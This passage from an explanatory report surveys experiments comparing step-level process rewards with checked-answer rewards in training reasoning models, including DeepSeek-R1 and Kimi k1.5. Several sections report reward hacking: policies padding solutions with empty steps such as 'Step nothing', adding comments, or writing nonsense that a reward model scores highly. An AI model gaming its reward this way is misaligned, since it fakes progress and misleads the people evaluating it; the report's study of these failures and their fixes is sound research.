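*Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested step rewards in a harder setting, by adding them to an exact check. The baseline reward was 1 if a program passed all its unit tests and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, because it doesn't show which attempt came closest when they all fail. The researchers, most of them at ByteDance, trained a PRM to score each line of code as the policy wrote it.

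The researchers labeled each line by whether the program up to that point could still be finished successfully. They sampled up to 20 completions from the line and ran the tests. If any completion passed, the lines so far got +1; otherwise, the line got −1. Once a program can't be finished successfully, adding more lines can't fix it, so they could find the first bad line by binary search, testing the middle of the program and then the middle of whichever half contained the change. A 32-line program needs at most six of these tests and 120 completions, compared with 640 completions for testing every line. The search method came from *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), a project that produced 1.5 million step labels on MATH problems.

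Dai and colleagues used the PRM in two ways: they added its line scores to the reward, and they used it as the starting point for PPO's value network, which estimates how much reward to expect. The second use gives PPO a better early estimate of which lines matter without changing the reward that the policy is trained to maximize. The table shows the percentage of problems that two similar-sized models solved on three programming benchmarks.

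| Use of the PRM | Qwen2.5-7B: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Doubao-Lite: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, unit tests only | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| Value network only | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| Line rewards only | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| Both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

Line rewards alone improved all six scores, by 0.2 to 4.9 points, the year's best result for adding step rewards to a verifier. But some of the gains were tiny, and using the PRM only for the value network raised the average score by about as much. A good part of the PRM's benefit therefore came from better credit assignment inside PPO, without any reward for individual lines.

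The PRM mainly helped with programs longer than about 100 tokens. On shorter ones it made no difference or slightly hurt performance. Dai and colleagues suggested that the policy had already explored the short problems well, and that feedback on intermediate steps was more useful on long ones.

The gains also depended on careful design of the line scores. With plain line scores, the policy could raise its total by writing more lines, so the researchers divided each score by the number of lines in the program. The policy could still raise its score by adding comments, which are easier to write than working code, so they gave comments a label of 0.

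They also kept the line rewards small compared with the test reward, weighting them by 0.25 for a program that failed its tests and 0.025 for one that passed. Because the line scores average between −1 and 1, a failing program could earn at most 0.25, and a passing one earned at least 0.975. Errors in the PRM's line scores therefore could not make a failing program earn more than a passing one.

The choice of training data for the PRM also mattered. Doubao-Lite scored 28.2% on LiveCodeBench when trained with unit tests and no PRM. It scored 29.8% with the best PRM, which was trained only on failed programs that had a beginning worth keeping. The other three PRMs gave scores below 28.2%. The one trained on all the collected data gave 26.9%, and two that used other ways of selecting the data gave 26.9% and 27.8%.

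### Rewards for empty steps

In October 2024, Gao and colleagues at a group led from Tsinghua University ran the most revealing of these experiments. (The 2022 overoptimisation study was by a different Gao.) They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, with PPO and tested it on MATH. One run used only a success reward, based on checking the final answer, and the others added scores from a learned reward model. They trained their PRM on hard rollout labels, using a 7-billion-parameter model to generate eight continuations from each step.

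| Reward during training | Most probable token each time | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success reward | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Success reward + ORM | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Success reward + PRM, after 1 epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Success reward + normalised PRM, after 2 epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Success reward + normalised PRM, after 5 epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |
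| Success reward + PRM with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Success reward + PRM with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Success reward + PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The ORM made no difference. Gao and colleagues reasoned that an estimate of correctness adds nothing when the exact answer is already available. With the PRM, the policy solved fewer than half as many problems after one pass through the training set as it had before any reinforcement learning.

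The cause was padding. When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which the PRM scored at 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which it scored at 0.97. None of the steps contained any mathematics. Later steps shrank to an emoji and then to "Step nothing", which still scored 0.13. The total reward, or return, was 146.42. Each step can score at most 1, so the solution must have had at least 147 steps.

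The policy got away with this because of how the reward added up. Gao and colleagues gave the success reward a weight of 5 and each step score a weight of 1. Compare a wrong solution of ten steps with a correct one of three, where every step scores 0.9:

- wrong, ten steps: 10 × 0.9 = 9.0
- correct, three steps: 5 + 3 × 0.9 = 7.7

If each step earns a reward of 0.9, six extra steps add 5.4, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. Adding steps is also much easier than solving a competition problem.

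A more accurate PRM wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because "Understand pattern" is useless but not false, and repeating it doesn't make it false. A rollout label has the same weakness, because a pointless step leaves the completer about as likely to succeed as before.

Gao and colleagues confirmed the problem by padding solutions themselves, then tried the usual remedies. Subtracting a constant penalty for each step still left some padded solutions with higher returns than the originals. Averaging the scores over the solution, as Dai and colleagues had done for code, worked better but failed when the padding repeated the final answer, because adding a step that scores above the average raises it. With code, the cap on line rewards ensured that such padding could never make a wrong program outscore a right one.

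The normalisation from *DeepSeekMath* held up for longer. After two epochs the policy scored 29.66%, just below the run with the success reward alone, but by the fifth it had dropped to 12.36%. Gao and colleagues used PPO and a different model, so this isn't a failed replication of the earlier result, but it suggests that step rewards that seem harmless in a short training run can cause a collapse in a longer one.

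### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to put a limit on what padding can earn. The first, Clip, picks a threshold η and replaces each step score r with

$$\min(r - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.8, for instance, a step that scores 0.9 receives a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.3 receives −0.5. Good steps therefore no longer add to the total reward, and bad steps reduce it. The wrong ten-step solution above would receive 0 in total, and the correct three-step one would receive 5. "Step nothing", which scores 0.13, would receive −0.67 each time the policy wrote it.

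The second, Delta, rewards the difference between neighbouring scores. For a solution with K steps and scores r₁ to r_K, the reward for step k is

$$\delta_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no step reward because the success reward already covers it. At first sight the formula looks backwards, since a step earns more when the next one is worse. But PPO credits a step with all the rewards from that point on, and in that sum almost everything cancels:

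$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_k$$

If the PRM scores the first four steps of a five-step solution at 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the Delta rewards for the five steps are 0.1, 0.5, −0.3, 0.6 and 0. The rewards from the first step onwards add up to 0.9, the PRM's score for the first step, and those from the third step onwards add up to 0.3, its score for the third.

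The return for a whole solution is therefore its first step's score, plus 5 if the answer is correct. It can't exceed 6, however many steps the policy writes. The wrong ten-step solution now earns 0.9, and the correct three-step one earns 5.9.

Delta also matters for the safety argument because it gives each step credit for its own PRM score and for the final success, but not for the scores of later steps. A step therefore can't earn more by setting up high scores later on. Uesato and colleagues had arranged something similar by treating each step as a separate episode. Because each step under Delta still gets credit for the final answer, the objective as a whole isn't process-based in the safety sense.

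Together, Clip and Delta stopped the collapse and raised the policy's accuracy on the MATH test set to 31.44%, compared with 30.58% for the success reward alone. The difference is 43 of the 5,000 test problems, which might be chance in a single training run. The success reward alone accounted for 5.68 points of the 6.54-point improvement over the untrained model.

Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When the models chose their most probable tokens, adding the repaired step rewards raised MATH accuracy in five of the six models and lowered it in one, with changes from −0.42 to +0.86 points. With random sampling, all six improved, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Given this consistency, the benefit is probably real, but it is small for the resources needed to build and run a PRM.

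Limiting the total also doesn't correct a PRM's mistakes about individual steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates PRMs as more vulnerable to padding than outcome-based rewards, but policies have exploited other weaknesses too. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes training a multi-step policy with a PRM that had been trained on 10,000 rollouts. The PRM's reward on validation data kept rising while the policy's success rate peaked and then fell. Training several reward models on different parts of the data didn't help, because all their scores rose together.

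*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) traces some of these failures to the step labels. In one experiment, policies trained on an ordinary supervised PRM learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that the PRM scored highly. The researchers then trained another PRM with the same supervised method and dataset, PRM800K, but replaced the original step labels with ones generated by their unsupervised PRM, and this trivial exploit disappeared. How a policy exploits a PRM seems to depend largely on the pattern of labels used to train that PRM.

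### What rollout labels measure

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team explained what was wrong with rollout labels. They had first tried the Math-Shepherd recipe on a large scale, with disappointing results. They then compared 7-billion-parameter PRMs trained on labels from three sources: rollouts, a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step, and the people who labelled PRM800K.

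They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on those without, so a PRM can't do well by approving everything. The four problem sets run roughly from easy to hard.

| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
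|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels were the best of the three on grade-school problems and by far the worst on olympiad problems. This fits the calculation above, since many sound steps get negative labels when the completer can rarely solve a problem. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on rollouts recognised a fully correct solution only 54% of the time, while the other two did so at least 86% of the time.

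*DeepSeekMath* cites a report that about 20% of the human annotations in PRM800K are wrong. Even so, the PRM trained on them performed best while using less than a third as much data.

The opposite error, a positive label on a wrong step, matters more for the original case for process rewards. In the milk problem, a completer that continues from the false statement that Mrs. Lim sold 24 gallons can easily still reach the correct answer, 616, so the step gets a positive label. Rollouts judge a step by whether the final answers match the answer key, and a trace error is by definition a mistake in a solution whose final answer is correct.

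Zhang and colleagues tested process reward models (PRMs) on ProcessBench solutions that had correct answers but wrong steps. A PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd dataset found the mistake in 3.8% of them on average, compared with 38.2% for the same base model trained on human labels.

This weakness had been easy to miss because researchers usually judged PRMs by best-of-N selection, which counts only final answers. When each PRM chose among eight solutions, the order was reversed. Rollout labels gave an average accuracy of 65.9%, the judge model 65.3% and human labels 64.9%. A simple majority vote beat all three at 66.2%. Such a test penalizes a PRM for rejecting a right answer because of its bad reasoning, but not for overlooking the bad reasoning.

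Zhang and colleagues kept an example only if the rollouts and the judge model agreed on where the first mistake was. Only about 40% of the examples in the set of 860,000 met this condition. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on a larger set filtered in this way scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, found 53.9% of the mistakes in solutions that reached right answers, and beat majority voting by 1.4 points in selecting solutions. They tested this PRM on selecting solutions and finding errors, not on training a policy.

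They also argued that a PRM trained on rollout labels is really a value model, which predicts future success. This affects how to read all the training experiments of this period. Wang and colleagues, Dai and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues took their step rewards from PRMs trained on rollouts, and *DeepSeekMath* also followed the Math-Shepherd recipe. These were process rewards in form, but they scored each step by its likely outcome. None of the four experiments tested the safety proposal, which was to reward steps that an overseer endorses regardless of their results.

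### A mixed record

Step rewards had a mixed record in training more capable policies on this evidence, and the results depended heavily on the alternative. They beat learned outcome models in both direct comparisons. Against exact checks, they brought modest gains in code and very small ones in mathematics, and only after researchers limited how much step reward a policy could receive. Without those limits, they could ruin a policy within one epoch. Two methods from 2025, PRIME and PURE, addressed how to keep a PRM current and how to add up its scores.

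All these experiments used small policies, with between 1.3 and about 7 billion parameters, and short solutions, capped at 512 tokens by Wang and colleagues and at 1,024 in *DeepSeekMath*. Longer solutions could have changed the result in either direction. They make it harder to tell from a final answer which steps mattered, and Dai and colleagues found a PRM most useful in that situation. But they also give a policy more room for padding.

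## Reasoning models trained on checked answers, 2024 to 2025

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first large reasoning model. In January 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published recipes for models with scores similar to o1's in mathematics and programming. Both companies had rewarded their models for checked results and trained them without PRMs. After that, it was hard to argue that a strong reasoning model needed step rewards.

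The scores in this section are historical. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, GPT-4 scores about 126, o1 142 and GPT-6 Astra 167 (*AI capabilities progress has sped up*; *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). Models have therefore gained more on the index since o1 than they did between GPT-4 and o1.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's post announcing o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), described the training briefly. OpenAI wrote that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one wasn't working. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem. OpenAI plotted both trends against computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same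 size required multiplying the computing power again.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. On the 2024 exams, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with "a learned scoring function" to 93%.

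OpenAI therefore had a reward model that was good at selecting solutions. OpenAI didn't say whether this model scored steps or whole solutions, or whether it was used in training. It also didn't say what reward o1 had learned from. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) notes that the exact details of how o1 works were not public. Users couldn't look for clues in o1's chain of thought because OpenAI hid it.

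Process rewards were a reasonable guess for how OpenAI had trained o1, because the company had published PRM800K sixteen months earlier and had described reinforcement learning with a PRM as a natural next step. *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (2024) hypothesized that the training evaluated each reasoning step and rewarded it for its contribution to the solution. *OpenR* (2024), which presented an open-source framework prompted by o1, combined process supervision with reinforcement learning. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) laid out a roadmap for reproducing o1 that made dense rewards central, meaning rewards given throughout a solution and not only at its end. All of this was informed speculation, which shows what researchers expected a strong reasoning model to need but isn't evidence about how OpenAI trained o1.

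OpenAI's post ruled out one kind of process reward. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the hidden chain of thought, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating a user. It wrote that the model had to express its thoughts freely for this to work, so "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". That excludes rewarding steps because they look acceptable, but OpenAI could still have used a PRM to reward steps for being mathematically valid.

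The passage also reverses part of the earlier safety argument for process supervision. Advocates had wanted to reward reasoning that people approved of, but OpenAI now worried that this would make the chain of thought less informative about what the model was doing.

### The recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero is the cleaner experiment because DeepSeek-AI took DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained, and applied nothing but reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

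Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI skipped this stage. Its researchers suspected that imitating people would limit what the model could discover, since written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them.

Each training step went as follows:

1. The researchers took 32 questions, with 16 solutions to each from the policy. A short template told the policy to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another.
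2. An accuracy reward depended on the result. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the reference answer. For code, it ran the submitted program on test cases.
3. A format reward depended on whether the reasoning was inside its tags. It had the same weight as the accuracy reward.
4. GRPO compared the 16 solutions to each question and updated the policy.

DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 of these steps and scored about 5.3 million solutions, without having a person or model judge their reasoning.

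The format reward was the only part of the recipe that concerned the working, and it required only that the working be present. It would have stopped affecting training once the policy had learned the format. If all 16 solutions to a question earn the same format reward, GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's average, leaving only the differences in accuracy.

DeepSeek-AI let the policy move a long way from its starting point. The penalty on KL divergence had a coefficient of just 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference policy with the latest one every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's drift but didn't hold it near the base model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that when a policy trained with a learned reward model moves far from its starting point, its true score eventually falls. An exact check leaves a policy much less to exploit, so DeepSeek-AI could continue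 training.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and taking a majority vote over 16 solutions raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The run took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. DeepSeek-AI estimated its cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour and excluding the cost of training the base model.

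### Longer reasoning in mixed languages

R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Its reward did not increase with length, unlike the step scores in Gao, Xu and colleagues' experiment, where each empty step added to the total. Longer solutions could raise R1-Zero's reward only by leading to more right answers.

Some of that text looked like self-correction. DeepSeek-AI asked three people to list words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found that the model used them five to seven times as often by the end of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In one solution, the model stopped partway through its algebra, wrote of an "aha moment", and began rechecking the problem from the first equation.

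At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of a solution from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it credits this change with a jump in both accuracy and length. The late surge in the use of "wait" came at about the same time, so the higher limit may explain part of it.

The words also don't establish that the model was checking anything. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the research for the journal Nature, pointed out that the training rewards every token in a correct solution, including those in tangents and dead ends. He thought it strange to train only on outcomes and then believe that the system had learned something about the process. That is a fair objection to reading the chain of thought as an account of how the model solved a problem, but it doesn't affect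 the accuracy figures.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, probably because the model's pre-training data was mostly in those two languages. A reward based only on the final answer does not penalize switching languages or writing reasoning that is hard to follow.

When DeepSeek-AI trained the second model, R1, it added a reward for language consistency:

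$$\text{language reward} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

This reward does apply to the process, but only to its language. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept the language consistent, while the model trained without it increasingly mixed languages. Mathematics scores hardly changed with the reward, and coding scores fell slightly. This small loss in performance is an alignment tax, whereas Lightman and colleagues had claimed a negative alignment tax, or a gain in performance, for process supervision.

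### Where the recipe failed

DeepSeek-AI first tried two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their solutions got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and couldn't use the extra reasoning to get more answers right. The researchers saw substantial gains only after moving to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

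Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because another experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that specialises in mathematics. After about 10,000 training updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a conventionally tuned version of the same model, scored 7.9% and 4.6%. The base model's prior training seems to matter as well as its size.

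Part of the reason is simple. Because GRPO learns nothing from a group of wrong answers, the base model has to find some right ones by itself. When it solves a question with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{16}$$

About 93% of groups contain a correct solution when the success rate is 15%, but only about 15% do when it is 1%. Kambhampati made the same point to Science News, saying that DeepSeek needed to start with a decent guesser and had one in V3-Base.

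V3-Base may have gained some of its ability from its pre-training data. DeepSeek-AI acknowledged that this data contained a good deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages holding many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it said it hadn't added on purpose. Reinforcement learning on checked answers evidently works without o1's outputs, because it also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before o1. R1-Zero's final score may still owe something to text written by OpenAI's models.

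DeepSeek-AI found that training smaller models to imitate R1's written solutions worked better than training them by reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained by imitation solved 72.6% of AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. Uesato and colleagues had counted such imitation as process-based training, but the steps imitated here came from a model that had learned to reason largely from outcomes.

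The step-reward experiments of 2024 all used policies with at most about 7 billion parameters, the range in which DeepSeek-AI had trouble early on getting long reasoning to help. They therefore compared outcome and process rewards in conditions where neither was likely to produce a model like R1-Zero.

### Tests as the reward for code

DeepSeek designed R1 to keep R1-Zero's reasoning while making it readable and useful for other tasks. Its training alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. The table gives the scores after each stage. Codeforces is a programming contest website whose ratings work like those in chess.

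| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 50.0% |
| R1 after fine-tuning on a small set of readable solutions | 59.0% | 1534 | 57.5% |
| R1 after the first round of reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 1687 | 63.5% |
| R1 after fine-tuning on a broader set | 78.1% | 1746 | 64.6% |
| R1, final version | 79.8% | 2029 | 65.9% |

DeepSeek-AI based the reward for code on tests. It used 17,000 contest-style programming problems, for which a program had to pass hidden tests of correctness and speed. Another 8,000 tasks came from bug reports on GitHub, and the corrected code had to pass unit tests. Dai and colleagues had used a similar reward as their baseline and improved on it modestly by scoring individual lines. DeepSeek-AI didn't publish a comparable experiment, so nobody outside the company knows whether line scores would have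 helped at this scale.

R1's coding scores depend on more than tests. R1-Zero, which had no imitation stage, reached only 1444 on Codeforces and 50.0% on LiveCodeBench. But outcome checks shaped much of the material that R1 imitated. DeepSeek-AI built the first fine-tuning set by sampling several solutions from R1-Zero for each of thousands of questions and keeping those with a correct answer and a readable format. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, then rewrote these solutions in clearer prose. The last round of reinforcement learning added learned preference rewards for general requests, but only in its final 400 steps, because the researchers had seen reward hacking when they used these rewards for longer.

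Even with an exact check, someone has to make sure that it tests the right things. For about 7,700 contest problems used in the first fine-tuning stage, the original tests weren't public, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new ones. The researchers discarded any test that known correct submissions failed, then chose from the rest the tests that caught known incorrect submissions.

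Slow checking also limited training. DeepSeek-AI did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing a change to a large piece of software takes so long. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, R1 resolved 49.2% of the issues, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. On Codeforces, where checking is quick, R1 reached a rating of 2029, compared with 1134 for V3.

Some of the AIME problems might have leaked into the training data. DeepSeek-AI removed text that overlapped with test questions, but conceded that this method misses paraphrases. The 2025 exam provides a partial check, because it took place after R1's training. R1 solved 75% of it and o1 solved 80%. On the 2024 exam, R1 had solved 79.8%.

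### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* has an appendix called "Unsuccessful Attempts", which covers two methods the researchers tried and abandoned early in the project. One was a PRM, and they gave three reasons for dropping it.

The DeepSeek team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. A GSM8K solution divides naturally into lines, each with one calculation, but a chain of thought from R1-Zero can run to thousands of tokens, in which the model tries an approach, expresses doubt about it and goes back. A labeller would have to decide whether "wait" begins a new step, and whether a dead end counts as a mistake if the model later abandons it.

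Judging whether a step is correct was also difficult. DeepSeek-AI wrote that automatic labels might not be good enough and that human labels were too hard to collect on a large scale. Zhang and colleagues' poor results with rollout labels on olympiad problems support the concern about automatic labels, and the effort needed to build PRM800K supports the concern about human labels.

The last reason was that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it to keep up with the policy takes more resources and complicates the training. DeepSeek-AI applied this objection to outcome reward models too, and used neither kind for reasoning tasks. The published evidence does not show that reward hacking is inevitable. In 2024, limits on step rewards had prevented the worst reward hacking, but only in fairly short runs on small models, and they might not have worked for 10,400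 steps on a much larger model.

DeepSeek-AI found the PRM good at reranking a model's best solutions and helpful in guiding a search, but judged its advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning too limited to justify the extra computation. This is a weaker claim than saying that step rewards made the policy worse. It also fits the earlier pattern, in which PRMs worked better for selecting solutions than for training.

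DeepSeek-AI published no figures for the PRM runs and did not say how the researchers labelled the steps, how large the policy was, whether they limited the total reward, or how accuracy changed. It is unclear whether the PRM that failed was a good one. The researchers cautioned that their failures did not mean these approaches could not produce effective reasoning models. The section describing the failures remained after peer review and appears in the supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

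The other abandoned method was Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the inspiration for rollout labels. DeepSeek-AI split answers into parts and used a value model to decide which parts to explore. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so the researchers capped the number, but then the search could get stuck on a mediocre answer. They also found it hard to train a value model accurate enough for the policy to keep improving. If the abandoned PRM was trained on rollout labels, it was in effect a value model too, and both methods may have failed for the same reason.

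### Kimi k1.5 reached similar scores

A second company arrived at much the same design in the same month, which is stronger evidence than one group's unsuccessful attempt alone. In *Kimi k1.5*, a report on Moonshot AI's reasoning model, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote that earlier published work on reinforcement learning for language models hadn't produced competitive results. They credited their own results mainly to training with longer contexts, which let the model write longer reasoning, and to a better method of updating the policy. They used no PRM, value model or tree search.

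The reward was again 1 or 0. For code it came from running tests, and for mathematics from comparing the final answer with a reference. Equal expressions can be written differently, so the team trained a model to decide whether free-form answers matched the reference. The reward therefore depends on a learned model again, but the model's task is much narrower than grading a line of reasoning because it is given the correct answer. DeepSeek-AI also found that a language model could reliably compare short answers with a reference, but was less suitable for comparing long or open-ended ones.

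Unlike R1-Zero, Kimi k1.5 learned from examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning began. The Kimi team left proofs out of the training questions, as DeepSeek-AI did, because an answer check can't grade them. It also removed questions that a model could easily guess, since a lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning.

DeepSeek-AI took more risk of rewarding lucky guesses. Its training data for R1 included 22,000 science questions, each with four to eight answer options. On a question with four options, a policy that guesses at random will be right in about four of 16 attempts. GRPO then reinforces those four solutions, however bad their reasoning. Over many questions, the lucky guesses should largely average out because the same bad reasoning will fail more often than it succeeds, but they add a good deal of noise.

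The table compares the resulting models. DeepSeek-AI took the o1 figures, which are for a December 2024 version, from OpenAI's reports. MATH-500 is the set of 500 problems on which Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Codeforces percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 79.2% | 96.4% | 96.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% | 95.9% | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 96.3 |
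| Kimi k1.5 | 77.5% | 96.2% | 94 |

The four models score almost the same in mathematics. The two 2024 AIME exams have 30 problems in total, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models. The Codeforces percentiles are less comparable because the developers didn't all use the same contests.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues' PRM picked a correct solution to 78.2% of the MATH-500 problems, choosing from 1,860 attempts at each. R1 solved 97.3% with a single attempt. The base models were different, so the increase doesn't measure the benefit of outcome rewards. But R1's score left little room for a PRM to improve results on the problems that had been used as evidence for PRMs. A PRM might still have made training faster or helped on harder problems. R1 and Kimi k1.5 were both trained without one, so their results can't show whether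 it would have.

### o3 and hand-designed selection

A month later, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared further reinforcement learning with an elaborate procedure for choosing among a model's attempts. Developers had often designed such procedures to improve programming systems.

OpenAI had built the procedure for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. It first gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems, producing a system called o1-ioi. The contest divides each problem into subtasks and allows 50 submissions per problem. For each subtask, the system worked as follows:

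1. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs.
2. It also wrote programs to generate 256 random test inputs, and others to check that those inputs obeyed the rules of the subtask.
3. The system grouped candidates that gave identical outputs on all the test inputs.
4. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, errors on the generated tests, and failures on the public tests.
5. It submitted the best candidates from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

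The researchers tuned the weights in this ranking on problems from earlier years. They then tested early versions of o3, o1's successor, without this ranking. o3 made 1,024 attempts at each whole IOI problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 that had used the most computing power.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 points |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, no selection strategy | 1807 | 156 (random choice) |
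| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that failed public tests | 2092 | – |
| o1-ioi, full selection strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The gold-medal threshold was about 360 points out of 600. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi would have scored 362.14 without any selection. So the model could often write a correct program, but the selection procedure couldn't reliably identify it.

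OpenAI attributed o3's success partly to checks the model had learned to run itself. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared its output with the solution's. This serves some of the same purpose as o1-ioi's generated tests. OpenAI wrote that such strategies emerged from end-to-end reinforcement learning and that no one had designed them for programming.

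The comparison isn't controlled. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, and the version that attempted the IOI problems was also trained on newer data. It attempted them after the contest, while o1-ioi competed live. The study didn't report how o3 would have done with the elaborate selection procedure, which might have raised its score further, so it shows only that o3 outperformed a weaker model that had expert help in choosing its answers. Although OpenAI described programming problems as objectively gradable, the study doesn't specify the reward used to train either model. This makes o3 weaker evidence for outcome rewards than R1-Zero, whose reward DeepSeek-AI described in full.

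## Why checked answers were enough

R1-Zero's reward differed from those in the step-reward experiments of 2024 in two ways. It depended on answers instead of steps, and it came from an exact check instead of a learned model. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* rules out neural reward models, "whether outcome-based or process-based". The result is therefore as much evidence for using exact checks over learned scores as for rewarding answers over steps.

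### Exact checks and learned scores

The table separates the two differences. Researchers have tried all four combinations, though with different models, tasks and lengths of training.

| | Reward for the answer | Reward for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score | ORM: modest gains in short runs | PRM: often ahead of an ORM, but padding can ruin the policy |
| Exact check | Answer matching or tests: R1-Zero and, for the most part, Kimi k1.5 | Proof software that checks every line: small gains and some small losses |

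Two cells in the same row have the same kind of judge and differ in what earns the reward. In the learned row, Wang and colleagues' process reward model (PRM) beat their outcome reward model (ORM) by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. The exact row is harder to fill because no program can check an arbitrary line of English reasoning. Formal proofs are an exception. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a proof can be written as a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes the list of remaining goals. Lean accepts each tactic or reports an error, so it can check steps as exactly as it checks the finished proof.

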